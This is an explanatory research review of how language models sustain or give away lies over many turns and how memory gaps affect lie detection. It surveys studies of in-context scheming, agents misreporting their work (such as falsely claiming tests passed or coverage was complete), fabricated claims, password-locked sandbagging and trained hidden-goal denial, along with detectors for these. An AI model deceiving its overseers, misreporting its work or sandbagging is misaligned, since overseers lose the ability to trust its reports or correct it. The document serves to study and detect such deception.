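In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Apollo gave models a goal and put them in situations where they could pursue it by deceiving their developers. When OpenAI's o1 had done so, it kept up the deception in more than 85 percent of its answers to follow-up questions.

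o1 almost certainly couldn't see its earlier reasoning when it answered, because OpenAI's API at the time gave developers no way to send it back. But the model still had its goal and the visible record of what it had done. It could therefore work out again why it might want to lie, without remembering having decided to.

*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) also measured whether a model's second lie agreed with its first. Each model was told to deceive on questions it could answer correctly, and if it did, it was asked a follow-up question. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

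| Model and where the instruction was | Lied again | Second lie consistent with the first | Lied again and consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, system prompt | 91% | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 81% | 87% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| o1-preview, user's message | 47% | 60% | 28% |
| Gemini, user's message | 7% | 59% | 4% |

o1 was more willing than GPT-4o to lie again, but its second lie failed to match the first about twice as often. One possible reason is that o1 had worked out part of its story in reasoning that it then lost, whereas GPT-4o writes no private reasoning. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter. Gemini lied in 94 percent of its first answers and then almost always stopped, perhaps because it took the instruction to apply to only one answer.

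Other models have admitted their lies readily. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told agents to deceive another agent into approving a flawed proposal, in conversations of up to four messages each. Afterwards they asked the deceiving agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false. The instruction to deceive raised the share of conversations containing a false claim by 75 percentage points, and the share in which the agent made a false claim and then admitted to one by 65 points. In the code-review task the two increases differed more, at 70 and 51 points. The agents may have confessed because nobody had told them to deceive the person asking.

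*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models trained to lie often don't try very hard to hide it, so asking "did you just lie to me" can be an extremely effective way to detect a lie.

A model's confession may be an inference from the record. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results and three false claims about how a study worked, all in the same confident tone. The author noticed inconsistencies and challenged the model. About 50 minutes after the first false claim, it listed what it had invented and wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single case, and the model could have recognised the claims as unsupported by comparing them with the study's files, without remembering making them up.

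Simply denying a lie takes few new details. *PICon* (2026) describes a more demanding way to question AI agents that play invented people. Another model interrogates the agent and follows each answer with a request for something more specific. If the character has a job, the interrogator asks for the company, the job title, the manager's name, the office location and the route to work. Each question, like the one about the test run's duration, adds a detail that the agent has to keep consistent.

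None of these experiments compared the same lie with and without the earlier reasoning, or before and after compaction. In several of them, the reason for lying stayed in the model's context. Apollo's models still had their goal, and in one condition of *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a model carries out a hidden objective and then answers four questions about it with the original instructions still in place. The results are therefore better evidence about models that can reread their reason for lying than about the coding agent, whose only motive was in its private reasoning.

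### Deception over many turns

Longer experiments have found a lot of deception, but they rarely separate keeping up one lie from telling new ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, had 11 models act as consultants to a start-up through 14 linked tasks. Another model supervised them, and events such as lost data or a sudden deadline put them under pressure. A third model then read the whole history and judged which exchanges were deceptive. The share of exchanges judged deceptive ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3.

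Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception", in which a model departs slightly from its instructions and, if nobody corrects it, eventually makes up evidence. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give an identifying number when it cited documents. Gemini kept leaving the number out but began claiming it had "internalized" the requirement. The auditing model found 7.1 percent more deception when it read the whole history than when it judged only the step after each event, partly because some omissions came several turns after the event.

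These rates count deceptive exchanges, so ten unrelated lies count the same as one lie repeated ten times. In this experiment, the supervisor also had a poorer memory of the conversation than the model, receiving recent exchanges word for word but only summaries of older ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine mostly newer models in *AgentDecept*, on tasks averaging 16 steps. Each task included a source of pressure, such as an order that conflicted with the user's request or a limit on searches. An AI judge compared the models' reports with what they had seen and done.

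| Model | Runs judged deceptive |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% |

Agents did not consistently deceive more in longer runs. When Zhang and colleagues limited the searches of DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, the models took many steps but seldom deceived the user about the outcome. Whether an agent deceives seems to depend more on how it reports a problem than on how long it has been working.

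Claude Opus 5's results also depend on the task. None of its 472 runs here were deceptive, but in the file-review experiment it claimed full coverage in 59 percent of its incomplete reviews. The two studies used different definitions and pressures, so neither figure is a general rate of lying.

### Do memory gaps make deception harder?

A model that deceives by following a private plan over many turns should do so less well when the plan disappears, as the models' secret words did in Hangman. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that the most dangerous misaligned models may need to be aware of their goal across many contexts to follow a coherent strategy without getting caught. If so, a model that loses its reasoning at every turn would have more trouble carrying out such a strategy. Compaction could also remove an instruction to keep something secret.

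A model doesn't need to remember a lie it would tell again anyway. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman. When asked to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery, it reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word forms. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and replied that it had no information. Both the belief and the denial come from the model's weights, so neither depends on what it wrote in earlier turns.

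Such training doesn't always work. The researchers left out a fourteenth model because it didn't lie consistently enough. They also found little evidence that most earlier models of this kind believed the opposite of what they said. Some may have come to believe the false statement, or learned to produce it by reflex. Either way, their story would be stable, but it wouldn't be a lie by the researchers' definition. Cooney and colleagues add that role-playing prompts may lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief.

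A model's earlier conduct can make similar conduct more likely. To build a collection of lies for training detectors, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, gave models long transcripts in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The models then wrote the next reply, which was often a lie. The coding agent might likewise repeat its claim partly because its transcript shows an assistant that makes such claims. Smyth and colleagues raise, but did not test, the possibility that training could have a similar effect if it rewards reports that merely look complete.

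Notes can also preserve a story, as they preserved the secret word in Hangman. If the coding agent had written in its notes that it skipped the tests and reported otherwise, it would again have access to both the truth and the lie. Anyone else who could open the notes could also read the admission.

These ways of reproducing a story work best when the story needs few arbitrary details. An agent inclined to say that its work is finished will probably say so again in turn 13, but it has no similar reason to give the same duration twice. If a summary has dropped three invented details, and the agent would independently reproduce each of them half the time, it gets all three right one time in eight. It can avoid this risk by saying that it didn't record how long the run took. The agent then has nothing new to invent, and the user still believes that the tests passed.

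## What can a questioner infer when a model's answers conflict?

Suppose the coding agent says in turn 13 that the test run took about four minutes. In turn 30 the user asks again, and it says nine. The agent never ran the tests and made up both figures. But an agent that did run them could give the same two answers if it read the real result in turn 13, lost it when the software cleared old tool results, and estimated in turn 30. The user can't tell these cases apart from the answers alone.

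A contradiction is evidence of lying only if lying models produce it more often than honest models with the same gaps in their input.

### How much one contradiction proves

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a model is lying once it has contradicted itself:

P(lying | contradiction) = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

Here *q* is the probability before the interview that the model is lying, *a* is the probability that a lying model contradicts itself during the interview, and *b* is the probability that an honest model does.

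In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 interviewed models are lying, and 30 of the liars contradict themselves. If the 900 honest models have memory gaps and 20 percent of them contradict themselves, they add 180 contradictions, so liars account for only 30 of the 210, or 14 percent. If the honest models have all their earlier text and only 3 percent of them contradict themselves, they add 27 contradictions, and liars account for 53 percent of the total.

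| What honest models can see | How often they contradict themselves | Chance of lying after a contradiction | Chance of lying after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3% | 53% | 7% |
| Text with gaps | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Unknown, either equally likely | 11.5% | 22% | 8% |

A lying model would probably contradict itself more often if it had gaps in its record of the conversation. But even if it did so 45 percent of the time, a model that contradicted itself would have only a 20 percent chance of being a liar. Real rates also depend on the questions. Similarly, contradictions were better evidence that human suspects were lying when interviews were designed to make lying harder.

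A second contradiction adds much evidence only if it has a separate cause. Two independent contradictions from a model with intact memory would raise the probability to 92 percent. If one missing test result explains both, the second adds almost no evidence.

### When the answers agree

Agreement is also weak evidence if the model can reread its first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then give a final answer. In some trials the model could see its first choice, and in others they replaced it with "xx". Without new advice, the model never changed its answer when it could see its first choice, but it sometimes did when the choice was hidden, because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

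Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. After receiving contrary advice from another model, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 39.2 percent when it was visible.

In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its earlier answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time but its own answer only 8.8 percent of the time, so it wasn't just copying. A questioner can therefore infer somewhat more from agreement when the model can check the answer itself. The coding agent has nothing to check "about four minutes" against, so it will probably repeat it.

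A questioner can get a more independent second answer by copying the conversation, removing the first answer and asking again. An agent that can still read a real test result should report the same duration each time. If the durations vary widely, the agent probably has no record to read, but it could be either lying or an honest agent that has lost access to its record. Even a stable answer could be a guess the model tends to repeat, as with its preferred words in Hangman.

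### What to record and what to vary

To interpret a conflict, a questioner needs to know what went into the model at each of the two turns, and the conversation on the user's screen is not enough to show this. For each detail worth recording, the questioner can try a corresponding change in a copy of the conversation.

| Record | Change in a copy | What the change can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact input, including the system prompt and tool results | Quote the relevant passages in a short prompt | Whether the model overlooked text it had |
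| Whether earlier private reasoning was in the input | Restore it or take it out | Whether the answer depended on that reasoning |
| Whether the software had compacted or cleared anything | Put the original text back | Whether the shortened record caused the conflict |
| The model version and sampling settings | Send the same request many times | How much the answer varies by chance |

A model can give a false answer by chance even when it assigns a higher probability to the true one. Shkolnikov showed two open models an equipment log with seven warnings, asked whether it recorded more than five, and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the software picked one. The usual sampling settings ruled out the false answer in most cases, but left it possible in 123 of 480 for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, even though the true answer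 was often more probable. A single "no" in a transcript could therefore be due to chance.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) generates 50 continuations from the same point to estimate how often a model would deceive. An answer the model gives half the time will usually appear in 36 to 64 percent of 50 samples, which is precise enough to distinguish a common answer from a rare one. The study also repeated the sampling after each sentence of the model's reasoning. The rate of deception often stayed steady for long stretches and then changed abruptly at one sentence, so whether a particular sentence is still in the input can greatly affect how often the model deceives.

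### Putting the missing text back

The operator may still have the full log of turn 3 even if the agent has lost it. If so, the operator can use the same comparison that could explain o3's false claims. They make two copies of the conversation just before turn 30, restore the missing text in one, and ask the same question 50 times in each.

If the answers no longer conflict in the restored copy, the gap probably caused the contradiction. This doesn't show that the agent was honest in turn 3, because a dishonest agent could use its old plan and exact wording, now back in its input, to repeat "about four minutes" every time. The operator therefore has to read the restored text too. A saved test result of 3 minutes and 48 seconds would support the agent's answer, while private reasoning about skipping the tests would show that it lied.

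If the answers still conflict after the missing text is restored, something else is at least partly responsible. The agent may have missed the restored text in a long input, or agreed with an assumption the user made. Quoting the key passages in a short prompt and asking a neutral question can test both explanations.

A more direct test of deceit is whether the falsehood depends on being able to fool someone. Shkolnikov gave his two models the role of an automated trader that had used a secret tip about a merger. A manager named Amy, who knew about the tip in only one version, then asked whether the trader had received non-public information. The models favoured concealment more when she didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. But the effect depended heavily on wording, shrinking to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when he phrased the question negatively.

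The questioner could tell the coding agent in one copy of the conversation that the user has the test server's log, and in another that the user has no other record. If the agent invents a duration only when the user can't check, deception explains this better than a lost record does. But mentioning the log could also make an honest agent more cautious, so the questioner should try several wordings.

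An ordinary user can do little of this. They can paste an old message into the chat, but the model receives it as the user's claim about the past.

### Consistency as a measure of honesty

Researchers who use consistency to measure honesty have to separate lies from answers that vary for other reasons. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this by varying the pressure to lie. In each of their 1,500 examples, the model gets one prompt that encourages a false statement, for instance by giving it a role to play. It also gets three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect ones if the fact has only two possible values. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record "no belief". They count a lie only when the model's statement under pressure contradicts a belief that stayed stable without it.

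In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at Anthropic that allowed for random variation in the model's answers. They asked each neutral question 20 times and kept those the model answered correctly at least 75 percent of the time. They counted a model as honest on a question if pressure lowered its accuracy by less than 20 percentage points.

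These methods suit facts that a model can produce in any conversation. The coding agent's test run happened in only one conversation, so once the record is gone, a questioner can't use neutral questions to recover what information the agent had in turn 3.

Other checks come closer to measuring correctness. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before a question, such as one about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then measured how much the answers shifted. Across 16 models, answers that shifted less were more likely to be right, although a model that told the same lie every time would also look consistent. The *AUC*, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer shifts less than a randomly chosen wrong one, was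 0.917 for arithmetic problems but only 0.597 for high-school statistics, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A model's reasoning can match its answer without either being honest. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model's statements matched the conclusions of its reasoning in about 98 percent of tasks. A model that decides to say something false and then says it counts as consistent by this measure. The model's honesty score was 44.8 percent, rising to 56.8 percent when a prompt made it reason in set stages.

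*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) identifies deception by a pattern of inconsistency in which a model is wrong in some contexts and right in others. On this account, a hallucinating model is always wrong, and a guessing model's answers vary without a pattern. The researchers asked models whether one entity could contact another under a set of rules, then compared the answer with a later answer to a simpler question. Shkolnikov objects that the later answer reflects what the model favours after an easier question, not what it believed before. The model may have found the first question too hard.

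A lie might also be less stable than the truth. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) suggests that small disturbances change deceptive answers more easily than honest ones, which may be why reasoning tends to make models more honest. If so, lies would vary more than honest answers across repeated samples. But the study measured whether models recommended deception, not whether they kept up a lie, and honest guesses also vary.

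### Asking about something else

A questioner can also look for signs of lying in answers that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, followed a model's statement with 48 yes-or-no questions. Some were about lying, some were simple facts, and some had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The researchers used forked questioning, with one question per copy, and combined the answers:

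P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

Each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The constant c and the weights w came from lies and truths that GPT-3.5 had told on instruction.

The detector separated lies from truths almost perfectly on new topics, with an AUC above 0.99, although GPT-3.5 never confessed when asked directly whether it had just lied. For lies told in pursuit of a goal, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog, the AUC fell to 0.76. When a model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user, the AUC was 0.42, worse than chance. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised it to 0.74. The best cut-off for calling something a lie also differed between settings, and a questioner without examples of known lies and truths couldn't choose it.

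The detector seems to measure whether a model is inclined to lie next. It gave false alarms for models that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, and missed lies by models that had since been told to be truthful. It might therefore miss the coding agent's lie once the reasoning behind it was gone.

Cooney and colleagues repeated the method with 50 unrelated questions on newer models. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The median was 0.85 when prompts told the models to lie, but 0.50, no better than chance, on models they had trained to conceal something. For a second detector, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read its internal activity as it answered. This detector scored 0.81 on the prompted models and 0.65 on the trained ones. A separate model that read the private reasoning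 scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues had much better results on the same kind of model. They trained detectors that use a model's internal activity on about 153,000 conversations, then tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the UK AI Security Institute. The AUC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, but only 0.63 for a model that secretly did badly at mathematics, perhaps because that model didn't believe it had this goal when asked.

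In one comparison, two models both denied having a particular goal. The denial was true for one and false for the other, and the detector told them apart with an AUC of 0.995. A questioner who reads only the words can't do that. Comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial worked about as well overall as the detector, but many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities.

In a test where a hint led models to abandon an answer they believed, keeping the earlier reasoning improved these detectors' performance on two large open models, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3.

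Lie detectors can also respond to something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier detectors that use a model's internal activity on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many failed, and every detector failed at least one further test designed to expose a misleading shortcut. In one of these tests, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, and some detectors tracked whether the answer followed the instruction rather than whether it was true. Asking the model directly does not always help either. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that adding an exchange about whether the model had answered truthfully improved detection on some datasets for Llama models but made it worse for Qwen.

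The simplest method is to show a model its own statements and ask whether any are false. Wang and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.82 this way, and 0.88 after training the model to be more honest. Quoting the conversation generally worked better than asking a follow-up question within it. The model can judge a statement without remembering that it lied, as long as it has enough information. For the claim about the 212 tests, it would need the list of commands from turn 3.

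A model can confess to an error it didn't make. One model, trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password, said it had made an error in 77 percent of its wrong solutions and 40 percent of its correct ones. If one solution in ten were wrong, about 82 percent of its confessions would be false.
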